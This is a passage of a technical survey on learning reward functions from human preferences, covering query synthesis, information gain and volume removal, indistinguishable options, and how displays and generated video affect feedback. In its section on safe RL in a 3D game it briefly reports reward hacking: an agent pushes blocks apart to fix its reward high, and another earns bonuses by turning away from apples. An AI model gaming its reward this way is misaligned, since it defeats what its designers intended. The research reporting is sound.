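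Zarecki and Markovitch therefore edit sentences directly. Their program replaces a noun, verb or adjective with one of the ten words closest to it in meaning and use, and discards replacements that break the grammar. It makes about four edits in a row, each time searching for the sentence that the current classifier labels with the least confidence. Some edits reverse the correct label, which gives the classifier a readable example on each side of the boundary. In five classification tasks, starting from only ten labelled sentences, these guided edits improved the classifier more than random edits did. A neural text generator trained on the same ten sentences produced lines like "x this film."

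The method's drawback is that it can only produce sentences a few substitutions away from the ones it started with. The experiments also did not test whether people find these sentences readable, because the labeller was another classifier, with an accuracy between 86% and 95%.

Bary found a way to use human knowledge without inventing text. Instead of changing a word and asking people whether the label changes, researchers can ask them directly which words matter. Crowd workers had marked the words that made each of 8,439 tweets positive or negative. A classifier restricted to the marked words and trained on a tenth of the data was right about 77% of the tweets it called positive. Without the restriction, it was right about only 71%, even when trained on all the data.

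### A crash or a drive in reverse

For robots, a simulator rules out impossible motions but not bizarre ones. When Katz and colleagues used information gain to choose queries about a simulated car, one query was a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and a car that left the road and began to drive backwards. The person's answer gives information about how much they care about avoiding collisions compared with staying in lane, but a driver would not normally have to consider anything like this choice.

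The choice rule encourages this kind of exaggeration. In the earlier example with a careful and an impatient owner, the answer provided 0.16 bits of information. If the two routes differed three times as much in both speed and clearance, each owner would pick her favourite 95% of the time, and the answer would provide 0.72 bits, even though the question would divide the possible weights in the same place. A program that maximises information gain therefore tends to push the options as far apart as the simulator allows, and the formula does not account for a crash being harder to judge than a lane change.

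Katz and colleagues decided to show only trajectories that some plausible driver would want. Their software draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the two sets, wᵢ and wⱼ, that maximise

p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The first part favours weights that are likely given the answers so far, and the second favours weights that are far apart, so that the options differ visibly. The balance between the two is set by μ. The software then finds the best trajectory for each set of weights and shows the pair. Toubia, Hauser and Simester similarly had two imaginary customers each assemble a product.

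This method can show a crash only if crashing is the best course for some plausible driver, such as one who gives collisions almost no weight. Once the answers have ruled out such drivers, researchers can't use it to ask whether bumping another car is worse than leaving the road, although an automated car might someday have to choose between the two.

It also excludes ordinary options that are second-rate. Suppose the living room had a fifth route, E, which scores 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for clearance. Route B is better on both, so E is never anyone's favourite and the method would never show it. Yet comparing A with E splits the owners at exactly 45°, the ideal first query that the original four routes couldn't provide. Comparing C with E splits them at 26.6°, which separates the owner at 15° from the one at 38°, and no question about the original four routes could do that.

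Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 of the more realistic queries. Katz and colleagues didn't test the information-gain queries on people, so the experiment can't show how much the realism improved the answers.

### ReQueST and the price of realism

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, treat realism as a matter of degree. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), can invent situations that a robot would rarely or never encounter in training, including dilemmas that separate one value system from another. The person labels each step of an imagined trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, though Reddy and colleagues note that comparing two options would also work in principle.

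ReQueST begins by learning a model of the environment. In the simplest version, the robot acts at random, and software learns from the recordings which starting situations are common and what tends to follow each action. The model can then assign a probability p(τ) to any trajectory τ by multiplying the probabilities of its starting situation and each later step. When the situations are images, a neural network first compresses them, reducing a 64-by-64-pixel picture from the car-racing game to 32 numbers. Searching among compressed images takes less computation and makes meaningless pictures less likely.

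The software then looks for trajectories worth showing. It has four objectives and creates a separate query for each:

- **Uncertainty.** Four copies of the reward model disagree about the trajectory, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- **High predicted reward.** The person sees what the model takes to be excellent behaviour and can correct it. In a navigation task, the model first assumed that if the goal lay up and to the right, going even further in that direction must also be good.
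- **Low predicted reward.** These trajectories show behaviour that the model considers unsafe, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.
- **Novelty.** The trajectory is as different as possible from those already labelled.

Each objective gives a score J(τ), and the software searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the second term penalises unlikely trajectories, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, the search might find two candidates for the cup-carrying robot. In one, the robot passes through the sofa, with J = 5 and log p = −10. In the other, it brushes against the armrest, with J = 3 and log p = −2. If λ is 0, the impossible motion scores higher, 5 to 3. If λ is 0.5, its score falls to 0 and the armrest motion's falls to 2. The scores are equal at λ = 0.25, and the armrest motion scores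 higher for any larger value.

After the person labels the steps, the software retrains the reward model and creates new queries. This continues until the person is satisfied with what the model has learned. The robot acts on the model only after that, so the person can label unsafe behaviour without the robot carrying it out.

Reddy and colleagues tested different values of λ in three tasks. They write λ = ∞ for a strict version in which every step must be the one the environment model predicts.

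| Task | Difference between training and test | Best setting | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Training on 5 to 9, test on 0 to 4 | An intermediate λ | A program that copied the labels of similar real digits |
| Navigation in a square | Start moved to the opposite corner, near a trap | λ = 0 | The true positions of the goal and the trap |
| Car racing | None | λ = ∞ | The true rules for scoring |

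Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the setup guaranteed the navigation result. Each query was a single step from the training start, and a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's side. No query could therefore get near the trap in the opposite corner with λ = ∞, whereas the robot could jump straight into it with λ = 0. They tested only these two settings and describe the task as a sanity check.

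The environment model for the digits had seen all ten, so it could produce the five missing from training. Departing somewhat from typical images helped, but departing too far made the results worse. The images chosen for uncertainty looked ambiguous but coherent, while those chosen for novelty were grainy and repeated the same few digits.

In car racing, the training and test situations were the same, so strange queries were less useful. They were also harder to understand. Even with a high λ, the search produced trajectories that Reddy and colleagues call incomprehensible, so the researchers had to start each query from a real recorded situation and restrict how the imagined scene could develop.

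No person answered any of these queries, though. The program that labelled digits returned a number for every image, even those in which a person might not have seen one. In the other two tasks, the simulated user always had access to the correct label. The experiment could detect the harm from wasting labels on situations that never come up, but not the harm from people guessing or giving up, which ruined Lang and Baum's results. With real people, the best λ for digits would probably have been higher. Only the researchers judged whether the racing scenes made sense, and tests of ReQueST with human labellers came later.

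Even with perfect answers, synthesising situations helped only under certain conditions. When the robot started next to the trap, a reward model trained on real behaviour failed completely, because that behaviour had never come near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position. But when Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models in the same situations used for training, ReQueST did no better than learning from labelled real examples, and sometimes did worse.

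### Making realistic options from the start

Several later methods control where the options come from, which reduces the need for a penalty like λ. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) also starts from a learned model of the environment. The robot plans by trying many sequences of actions in the model and gradually improving them. The software keeps both the poor early attempts and the good late ones, so that people don't have to choose between near copies. It then picks pairs of these simulated attempts by information gain.

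In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), each option is the behaviour of a complete controller that reacts to what happens at every step. The software runs the latest learned controller and an alternative, such as one from an earlier round, from the same starting point. Because each trajectory comes from actually running a controller, neither can contain an impossible movement, such as a jump through a sofa. But the person sees only the differences that the available controllers happen to produce.

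*CRED* (2026) designs the environment as well as the query, because the environment determines which trajectories are feasible and which features are observable. This could solve part of the problem with the crashing car. If the cup-carrying robot needs to learn how its owner weighs speed against clearance, it could generate the same room with an armchair moved, so that two normal routes make different trade-offs between the two.

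Language models can edit motions much as Zarecki and Markovitch edited sentences. *PRIMT* (2025) describes a system that changes some steps of a preferred trajectory to make it worse, so that the reward model can learn which steps mattered. A language model checks whether the edited version is worse, and the system discards it if not. No person has to look at a strange trajectory, but the check depends on the language model's judgement of what people would prefer.

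Nadagouda and colleagues change the choice rule instead. In their model, a person's ideal is a point in a space of options, and people prefer whichever option is closer to it. Their rule also assumes that judgements become less reliable as options get further from the ideal. If p and q are the squared distances of the two options from the ideal, the chance of choosing the first is the logistic function of

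(q − p) / (σ √(p² + q²))

where σ sets how unreliable people are in general. Suppose someone's ideal is 1 on some scale, and σ is 0.5. Between options at 0.1 and −0.1, the person picks the closer one 63% of the time. Between 1 and −1, this rises to 88%. Between 10 and −10, it falls back to 63%, because both options are now so far from anything the person wants that the comparison means little. With the usual constant amount of noise, the last pair would look like the easiest of the three. The new rule therefore steers the calculation away from extreme options before anyone has to look at them. But distance is only a stand-in for comprehension: a half-faded 5 lies right between two familiar digits, and people still couldn't say what it was.

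## Options too similar to tell apart

People can also struggle to compare two ordinary situations that are almost the same. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. Her ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, with every value equally likely. To halve this range, the robot might ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect observer's answer would show whether her ideal is above or below 5, but a real owner would see no difference between the two movements.

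### Why an even split favours near ties

Comparing 2 with 8 metres per second would divide the range at the same point, and the owner could easily see the difference. Volume removal, which picks the query expected to rule out the most weights, gives the wider pair no credit for this. In fact, Bıyık and colleagues prove that no query scores higher under volume removal than one that shows the same option twice. With two options, the proof takes four steps:

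1. Let p be the chance that the person answers A, averaged over all the weights that are still possible. The chance of B is then 1 − p.
2. Answer A leaves a share p of the total volume, so it removes 1 − p. In the same way, B removes p.
3. A comes up with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the expected removal is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). This is never more than ½, and it equals ½ only when p is ½.
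4. If the options are identical, every possible person picks each of them half the time. That makes p exactly ½, so no other query can do better.

The answer provides no information about the weights, because it had the same probability under every set of them. The version of volume removal that counts only the less helpful answer has the same flaw, since p and 1 − p can't both be more than ½.

Near copies score almost as well as exact copies, whatever the system has learned so far. A clear contrast gets a top score only if the remaining probability is split evenly between owners who prefer A and owners who prefer B. Suppose 70% of it belongs to owners who prefer A by 4 points and 30% to owners who prefer B by 4 points. The expected removal is then 0.43. If the options were so alike that each owner preferred one by only 0.2 points, the expected removal would be 0.499. Volume removal would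 therefore pick the near tie, which yields 0.006 bits of information, over the clear contrast, which yields 0.76.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that search programs usually get stuck on a reasonably good query before they reach the useless optimum.

### Counting the person's uncertainty

Their remedy is to choose queries by information gain, the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it:

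information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

A good query has an answer that the system can't predict but the person can give confidently.

Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about an owner, and they predict opposite answers. The system's uncertainty is then always 1 bit, and volume removal always gives the top score of ½. Only the owner's uncertainty changes with the difference in score between the options:

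| Score difference | Chance that she picks the option she likes more | Her uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.13 bits | 0.87 bits |

The query with a difference of 4 is worth about 120 times as much as the one with a difference of 0.2. A query with identical options is now the worst instead of the best.

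Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures in four simulated tasks: an artificial control system, a car, a ball-tossing robot and a reaching arm. For each task they drew 100 random sets of weights, and the software chose questions from a ready-made bank. In every task, information gain needed fewer questions to bring the estimated weights close to the true ones, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. However, its questions were only slightly easier than random ones, so much of the gap between the two measures comes from how hard the volume removal questions were.

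Real people noticed the difference too. Fifteen participants answered questions about the simulated car and the ball-tossing robot, and 12 about a real robot arm. They first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings. They also reported fewer information gain pairs they couldn't tell apart, although this difference was statistically significant only for the car and the ball-tossing robot. Participants in those two tasks also watched one motion based on each set of learned weights and preferred the one learned through information gain.

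This study couldn't count wrong answers because nobody knew the participants' true weights. Other experiments give participants a goal, so each question has a right answer. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and picked the one that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. The smaller the true difference in score, the less often they picked the right clip. *DAPPER* (2025) also let participants say they couldn't tell, which they did for around 60% of the most similar pairs. When they did choose a clip, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the clips differed enough.

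Information gain can't eliminate close calls. In the simulations, it reduced wrong answers mainly in the early questions. Once the range of possible weights has narrowed, the formula gives the remaining close calls a low value, but one of them may still be the best question left.

### Ties, costs and when to stop

One way to handle a close call is to let people say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer, with a threshold δ for the smallest difference in score that a person notices. The chance of choosing A becomes

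P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

and the chance of choosing B has the same form. The remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a person facing two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If A is better by 4 points, she picks A 95% of the time and says "about equal" only 4% of the time.

Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers with this option, and the system learned faster. Part of the improvement came from the ties themselves, because an owner who finds two routes equally good has revealed roughly how she trades speed against distance. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded the ties, learning slowed in three of the four tasks and hardly changed in the fourth. The option also helped when the system had to estimate each user's δ.

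A real person may also say "about equal" because she can't tell the options apart. Her answer then gives no information about her weights. But the formula assumes that she sees both options properly and likes them about the same, so the system still treats the answer as evidence that her weights lie near the dividing line. Separate buttons for "I like both the same" and "I can't tell them apart" would avoid this confusion.

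Questions also take time and effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from each query's information gain and stop when even the best remaining query has a negative result. The cost can be the same for every query or can depend on how hard the query is to interpret. In one version, queries are cheaper when one feature differs much more than the others:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

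The term ε sets the base penalty for asking a question. For the cup-carrying robot's four routes, this penalty would change the first question from A against C to A against D, which is almost as informative (0.976 bits against 0.986) and in which one difference between the routes dominates slightly more. If ease of interpretation counted for much more, the robot might compare two routes that differ only in speed. The owner would find that easy, but her answer would only show whether she likes speed, and the robot needs to learn how much distance from the sofa she would give up for speed.

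The argument for the stopping rule is that the answers to several questions overlap, so together they provide at most the sum of the information each would provide if asked now. If no single question is informative enough to justify asking it, a series of them isn't either. In simulations, with ε tuned on 100 other simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best moment.

However, the proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance, but a real system chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. One answer can make the next question worth more than any question was before. For example, a question about spills may be worth asking only after the owner has revealed that she worries more about spills than scratches. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) withdrew the first paper's related claim that picking the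 most informative question each time comes close to the best possible sequence. It kept the stopping rule, even though the rule's proof has the same gap.

### Information per second

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure how many seconds a question takes to answer and choose questions by bits of information per second. Their system learns which words have positive or negative connotations. An annotator can label one word, pick and label the most positive or negative word in a list, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. The researchers timed 83 people on picking and 63 on ranking. For a list of n words, picking took about 4.01 + 0.63n seconds and ranking about −0.32 + 4.41n seconds.

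In simulations, reaching 75% accuracy took 1,310 single labels, 468 picks from four words or 191 rankings of four words. At the measured speeds, the labels would take about 95 minutes, the picks about 51 and the rankings about 55. Ranking needs far fewer questions than picking but takes slightly longer.

Picking from a list provides the most information per second when the list has three words, because longer lists increase reading time proportionally more than information. Ranking works best with ten words, the longest list considered. Choosing the question type this way cut learning time by more than 57% compared with single labels. The response times came from real people, but the answers were simulated from existing ratings, so the result doesn't show whether people make more mistakes when they rank ten words.

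### Distinct options that never get better

People may dislike a robot's questions even when they can easily tell the options apart. A robot that chooses questions by information gain keeps presenting contrasting options from across the whole range, including ones its owner has already shown she doesn't want. In the 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that this can make people think the robot hasn't understood their preferences, even though it has learned them.

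CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, samples options from a probability distribution, asks a person to rank them, and shifts the distribution towards the ones she ranked highly. The options improve, but they are often too similar for her to compare. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) combines CMA-ES with information gain. The resulting method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from the distribution and shows her the set with the highest information gain.

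Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users who each ranked four options 30 times. With eight features, information gain, CMA-ES and the combination of the two learned the preferences about equally well. The average quality of the options over the session, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0 for information gain, 0.69 for CMA-ES and 0.75 for the combination. With 32 features, the combination also learned the preferences best.

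Fourteen people then tried all three methods on a robot arm that handed them objects and on a small robot that expressed emotions through gestures. They rated ease of use and how much the robot seemed to adapt to them from 0 to 8, and ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best):

| Method | Ease of use | Adaptation | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
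| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

Plain information gain came last overall, even though people found it slightly easier to use than CMA-ES. The combined method was significantly better than information gain on adaptation and overall rank, but not on ease of use. These ratings measure people's experience of teaching the robot, not how accurately each method learned their preferences.

### Balanced questions in market and health research

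Survey designers have long made close comparisons on purpose. In a practice they call utility balance, each question offers two products that the respondent should value about equally, according to the current estimate. Health researchers often do something similar when they ask people to choose between treatments or services. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of such experiments, found that 13 of 25 used D-efficient or D-optimal designs, which aim to minimize the overall uncertainty of the estimates. According to *A Comparison of Ordered Categorical versus Discrete Choices*, a survey of blood donors, D-efficient designs satisfy both utility balance and minimal overlap, which means that the options share as few characteristics as possible. A respondent may therefore have to weigh many differences at once between two options she likes about equally.

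Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that the error in people's ratings was 16% larger for balanced questions than for a fixed set in which the features varied independently. They used a widely used survey method in which respondents rate how much they prefer one product to another, in this case laptop bags. Eighty people answered balanced questions adapted to their earlier answers, and 88 answered the fixed set. The result contradicts some researchers' suggestion that people take more time over balanced choices and therefore make fewer mistakes.

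Balancing can also bias the estimates. Suppose a handle is worth 30 points to a respondent and a logo 20, and each of her ratings is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low. The first question compares the two features, so her answer should be 10 points in favour of the handle.

- If she answers 30, the logo looks less valuable. The next question with the smallest expected difference is therefore the logo against no logo. Suppose she answers this one correctly, with 20. The software then puts the handle at 20 + 30 = 50.
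- If she answers −10, the handle looks less valuable, so the next question is about the handle alone. She correctly answers 30, and the software puts the logo at 30 + 10 = 40.

On average, the handle is estimated at 40 instead of 30 and the logo at 30 instead of 20. Both errors are 10, but the logo's is larger in proportion to its value. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. Similarly, the software selects a question partly because earlier mistakes made it look balanced. In their simulations of surveys like the laptop bag one, the bias was roughly 12% to 18%.

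These results come from ratings, and choices behave differently. If every pair in a rating survey were perfectly balanced, all the ratings would be zero, and weights twice as large would fit them equally well. In a choice survey, an unbalanced question is wasteful because everyone picks the same option. Hauser and Toubia found no such bias in one adaptive method that uses choices, and showed that the best choice questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately. A designer who uses this result but overestimates people's accuracy will choose questions whose options are too close.

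A question can be balanced at the central estimate and still be easy for the respondent. If half of the plausible respondents strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, their preferences average out to indifference, but each of them has a clear answer. Selecting questions by information gain favors questions of this kind.

### When the noise model is wrong

Choosing questions by information gain avoids near ties only because the choice rule predicts that people will be unsure about them. If the rule predicted that people never made mistakes, the calculated gain from comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second would be a full bit. Smaller errors in the rule matter too. If the software's estimate of an owner's sensitivity is 20 times too high, it treats a score difference of 0.2 as a difference of 4 and calculates a gain of 0.87 bits for a question that provides 0.007. Bıyık and colleagues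 acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and propose learning that model separately for each user.

A large difference in score can also be hard to see. Suppose the owner has a valuable vase, and one route passes 2 centimetres closer to it than the other. If she cares enough about the vase, the score difference could be 4, but she may not notice 2 centimetres in a video. If she perceives only a tenth of the difference, she picks the safer route 60% of the time instead of 98%, and the question provides about 0.03 bits instead of 0.87. The software still updates as though she were 98% reliable, so 40% of the time it assigns 98% probability to the wrong preference.

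Options that look completely different can also be hard to choose between. An owner may like a fast route close to the sofa just as much as a slow route far from it, so making options visibly different won't help her decide.

Several newer methods estimate the difficulty of a question separately from its score difference. *CLARIFY* (2025) compares a neural network's summaries of two clips to measure how different the clips are. It learns from earlier answers how large a difference people usually find clear, then favours pairs that differ by that much. *MAPLE* (2024) uses people's feedback to avoid difficult queries while still looking for informative ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces the single noise level with a separate one for each feature in each query. Setting it to zero for speed, for instance, assumes that the owner ignored speed when she answered. The robot sets these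 values before it asks, so they are still assumptions about her attention.

A more elaborate choice rule can bring back the original problem. Nadagouda and colleagues use a rule that discourages extreme comparisons, but it makes the reliability of an answer depend only on the ratio between the two options' distances from the person's ideal. Under this rule, an owner whose ideal speed is exactly 5 metres per second is just as likely to choose correctly between 5 and 5.01 as between 5 and 10. The best spacing between the options is also proportional to the system's uncertainty, so the options get closer together as the robot learns. Nothing in the formula stops them from becoming too similar for a person to tell apart.

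## How the display changes the answer

People judge a robot's movements from a display, usually a short video. Whoever makes the video has to settle several things that the query calculation leaves open:

- the viewpoint: a camera above the living room shows the cup-carrying robot's whole route, but not how high it holds the cup
- the length of the clip, which determines whether viewers see what a movement leads to
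- the playback speed, which can make a movement look hurried or gentle
- the quality of the picture, since a small or blurred image can hide a light touch
- the sense of scale, which tells viewers whether the gap beside the sofa is 20 centimetres or 60

These choices can change the weights that the system learns. In the earlier example, the owner had a weight of 2 on speed and 4 on distance from the sofa, so she preferred the wider route A to the faster route B by one point. Suppose a video makes every gap look half as wide as it is. Route A's extra 0.4 metres of room looks like 0.2, and her preference for A shrinks to 4 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 points. She now picks A 55% of the time instead of 73%. An owner who saw the gap correctly but had a weight of only 2 on distance would answer the same way, so the system learns a weight of 2 instead of 4.

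If the display hides a feature completely, the weight learned for it tends towards zero. For example, the calculation might include how hard a gripper presses. If the screen doesn't show the pressure, people choose as though it didn't matter, and the system learns to treat it as unimportant to them.

### Features that a video cannot show

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm moving a can between two tables. Participants said they would consider contact force and power use if they had the information, but the videos showed neither. One participant overlooked a small collision between the can and the table. All 12 preferred the front view, but no single camera was best for everything. To illustrate important moments, Lyu and colleagues used the front view for the can's highest point and a view from above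 for its distance from the table's edges.

They then built a labelling system with buttons that replay such moments and charts of each movement's most unusual feature. In a test with 42 people, half used this system and half saw only the two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs, 10 of them twice. On the repeated pairs, people who saw only the videos gave the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 89% for those using the system, who took about 39% longer. However, the system also changed the order of the pairs and told people when they had been inconsistent, so the charts and replays may not account for the whole improvement. The two groups reported similar confidence in their answers.

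Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a person who watches the same video twice can't see a collision that the camera hid. But ordinary video does show many mistakes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, consider the objection that reward models misjudge robots because they have no access to force, touch or sound. They reply that people without these signals still notice failures that the models miss, such as nuts spilling outside a plate. However, this comparison uses human judgement as the standard, so it can't detect a harmful force that the human judges also missed.

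### The same 25 pairs on three displays

To test the effect of the display directly, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people a small wheeled robot driving past boxes and a standing person in a simulated room. Participants saw the robot on three displays: a virtual reality headset that put them in the standing person's place, a flat video from the same position, and a flat video from above. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs of paths on every display, which produced 2,325 answers. The displays came in random order, as did the pairs on each. The two paths in a pair played one after the other, and participants couldn't replay them.

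| Displays compared | Average agreement | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and view from above | 69.2% | 9.6% |
| Virtual reality and flat first-person view | 68.6% | 11.8% |
| View from above and flat first-person view | 67.0% | 14.2% |

Two sets of random answers would agree 50% of the time. When people answered differently in virtual reality and on a flat display, they tended to choose the shorter, straighter path on the flat display, which sometimes took the robot closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not run significance tests on these differences, because the two paths in a pair could differ in many ways at once.

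The display may have caused only some of the 30% of answers that changed, because people also change their minds when they see the same pair twice on the same display. The study didn't measure how often that happened. If these participants were as consistent as those who watched plain videos for Lyu and colleagues, they would have disagreed with themselves about 21% of the time, leaving only about 10 percentage points for the display. If they were as consistent as the group with extra information, the display would account for about 20 points. Both estimates rely on participants who judged a different robot and task and could replay the videos, so they give only a rough idea of the possible range.

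Consistency also depends on the question. For *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each scored 200 duplicate samples of a robot moving among people. Their agreement with their own earlier scores was "almost perfect" on one question but generally lower on another, about how the robot should move to reach its goal. A proper baseline for the virtual reality study would therefore need the same pairs, question and display.

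The pairs came from a method designed to make answers more repeatable. *EnQuery* (2024) describes training several control programs to behave differently in the same scene, so that both paths have the same start, goal and obstacles. The reasoning is that people answer more consistently when only the paths differ, and that less can be learned from a query when answers are inconsistent.

The two flat displays agreed with each other no more than with virtual reality, which suggests that flatness was not the main reason for the disagreement. The shift towards shorter paths still suggests that the display had some systematic effect, since random changes of mind would not favour one kind of path.

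De Heuvel and colleagues also trained a separate navigation program on the answers from each display. The program trained on answers from virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on answers from the overhead view and 1.25 metres for one trained without any preferences. The program trained on answers from flat first-person videos took longer routes, averaging 5.4 metres against 4.9 for the others. Some of these differences could come from chance in the answers or the training.

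Participants felt most confident in virtual reality, and 81% ranked it as the most useful display, but this doesn't show that their answers were more accurate. A headset gives a better sense of how close the robot comes, but a view from above may be better for comparing the lengths of two paths. De Heuvel and colleagues recommend using the same display throughout a dataset. This avoids mixing answers that mean different things, but any distortion in the chosen display then affects every answer.

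### People scoring a learned simulator's clips

A computer can also generate the video. ReQueST asks about imagined situations before the robot acts, and its original tests used programs in place of people. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it with human contractors in a 3D computer game. The software had to learn to control a character that collected apples in an arena. In one version, the character could fall off the edge. In the other, its reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so bumping into them could corrupt the reward.

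1. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each, or 160 person-hours in total, exploring the arena while trying to avoid the dangers.
2. A neural network learned from about 10 million frames of this exploration to predict what the character would see after each action.
3. The network generated clips of 50 frames, each covering less than a second of movement at a resolution of 96 by 72 pixels.
4. Contractors drew a curve showing how well the character was doing at each moment. They spent eight hours on 500 clips of random movement and two hours on 200 clips that the reward model had rated especially high or low.
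5. To decide what to do, the software imagined 128 sequences of actions and carried out the first half of the one with the highest predicted reward, then planned again.

Each clip took about 90 seconds to score. Contractors could move back and forth through the frames and redraw the curve until they were satisfied. They also needed detailed instructions on what each height on the curve meant, because a score of 5 had to mean the same distance from an apple in every clip.

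In the version with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which the character fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. After training, the ReQueST character ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard one ate all three. In the version with blocks, the standard character learned to push the blocks apart, which set its reward permanently high, and it barely collected any apples. Only ReQueST learned the task in this version.

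These results show that people can give useful feedback on generated clips, although the "real" environment was itself a computer game. Poor clips also limited what people could teach. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks weren't visible in the first frame, the network added some in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues changed the starting positions to keep the blocks in view.

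The scoring rules could not fully solve this problem. On a scale from −10 to 10, contractors were to give −10 when the character got too close to danger, and 0 when no apple was visible or the clip was too blurred to understand. The reward model therefore received the same score for a blank wall as for a scene nobody could make out, even if the character was at the edge. A separate "can't tell" label would have let the software discard those frames.

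Blur also made it harder to judge distances consistently, which mattered because the character's behaviour depended on exact scores. To encourage it to eat apples instead of standing beside them, the software added a large bonus whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then quickly dropped, as it should when an apple disappears. If the predicted reward was slightly too low, eating an apple earned no bonus. The character also sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

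Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor clip quality caused most of the reward model's mistakes. The character's performance stopped improving after about 250 scored clips, so scoring more clips like them would probably not have helped much. More exploration data improved the pictures, but the benefit levelled off at around 100,000 recordings, and some blurring remained.

### Learning about danger from safe recordings

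Because the contractors had made mistakes, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the simulator needed a few real falls in its training data. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new simulator on the rest and had contractors score new clips. The resulting character was about as safe as before. The contractors had given low scores whenever it came close to the edge, and that was enough to teach it to stay away.

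This works only if people can see signs of danger before the harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there may be no intermediate situation for people to mark as too close. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead, hoping that the simulator will apply what it learns to porcelain.

### Video models that imagine a robot's actions

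Newer simulators produce much more realistic clips. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapts a general video generator to predict what a robot arm's cameras would see after each action. The model was trained on more than 95,000 recordings, about 19,000 of them failures, from 564 scenes. It can keep a scene coherent for over 20 seconds.

People watched the generated attempts and marked each one as a success or a failure. Guo and colleagues then trained the robot's control program on the successful ones. This raised its success rate from 38.7% to 83.4% on tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions. The method also ranked control programs accurately without running them on a real robot. But a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that each clip shows what would really have happened.

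A clip can look convincing and still show something impossible. When a model generates only one camera view, an object may jump into the gripper before the gripper touches it, so a viewer could mark a failed grasp as a success. Guo and colleagues greatly reduced such errors by also generating the view from a camera on the robot's wrist, but their model remains weak on precise interactions.

Longer clips bring another problem. The model generates them in pieces, each starting from the last, so a small error can grow. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes also training a model on its own generated sequences, so that it learns to cope with its earlier errors. In a blind comparison, human raters preferred the resulting videos 80% of the time, but they were judging the videos, not choosing how they wanted a robot to behave. To learn whether generated clips give reliable preferences,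 researchers would need to show people the same pairs of movements both as real recordings and as generated clips, and repeat some pairs within each format.

### Single actions are hard to picture

Some systems ask people to judge a robot's next action instead of a complete movement. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) lets the robot ask such questions while it works, but only when the expected benefit of the answer is high enough.

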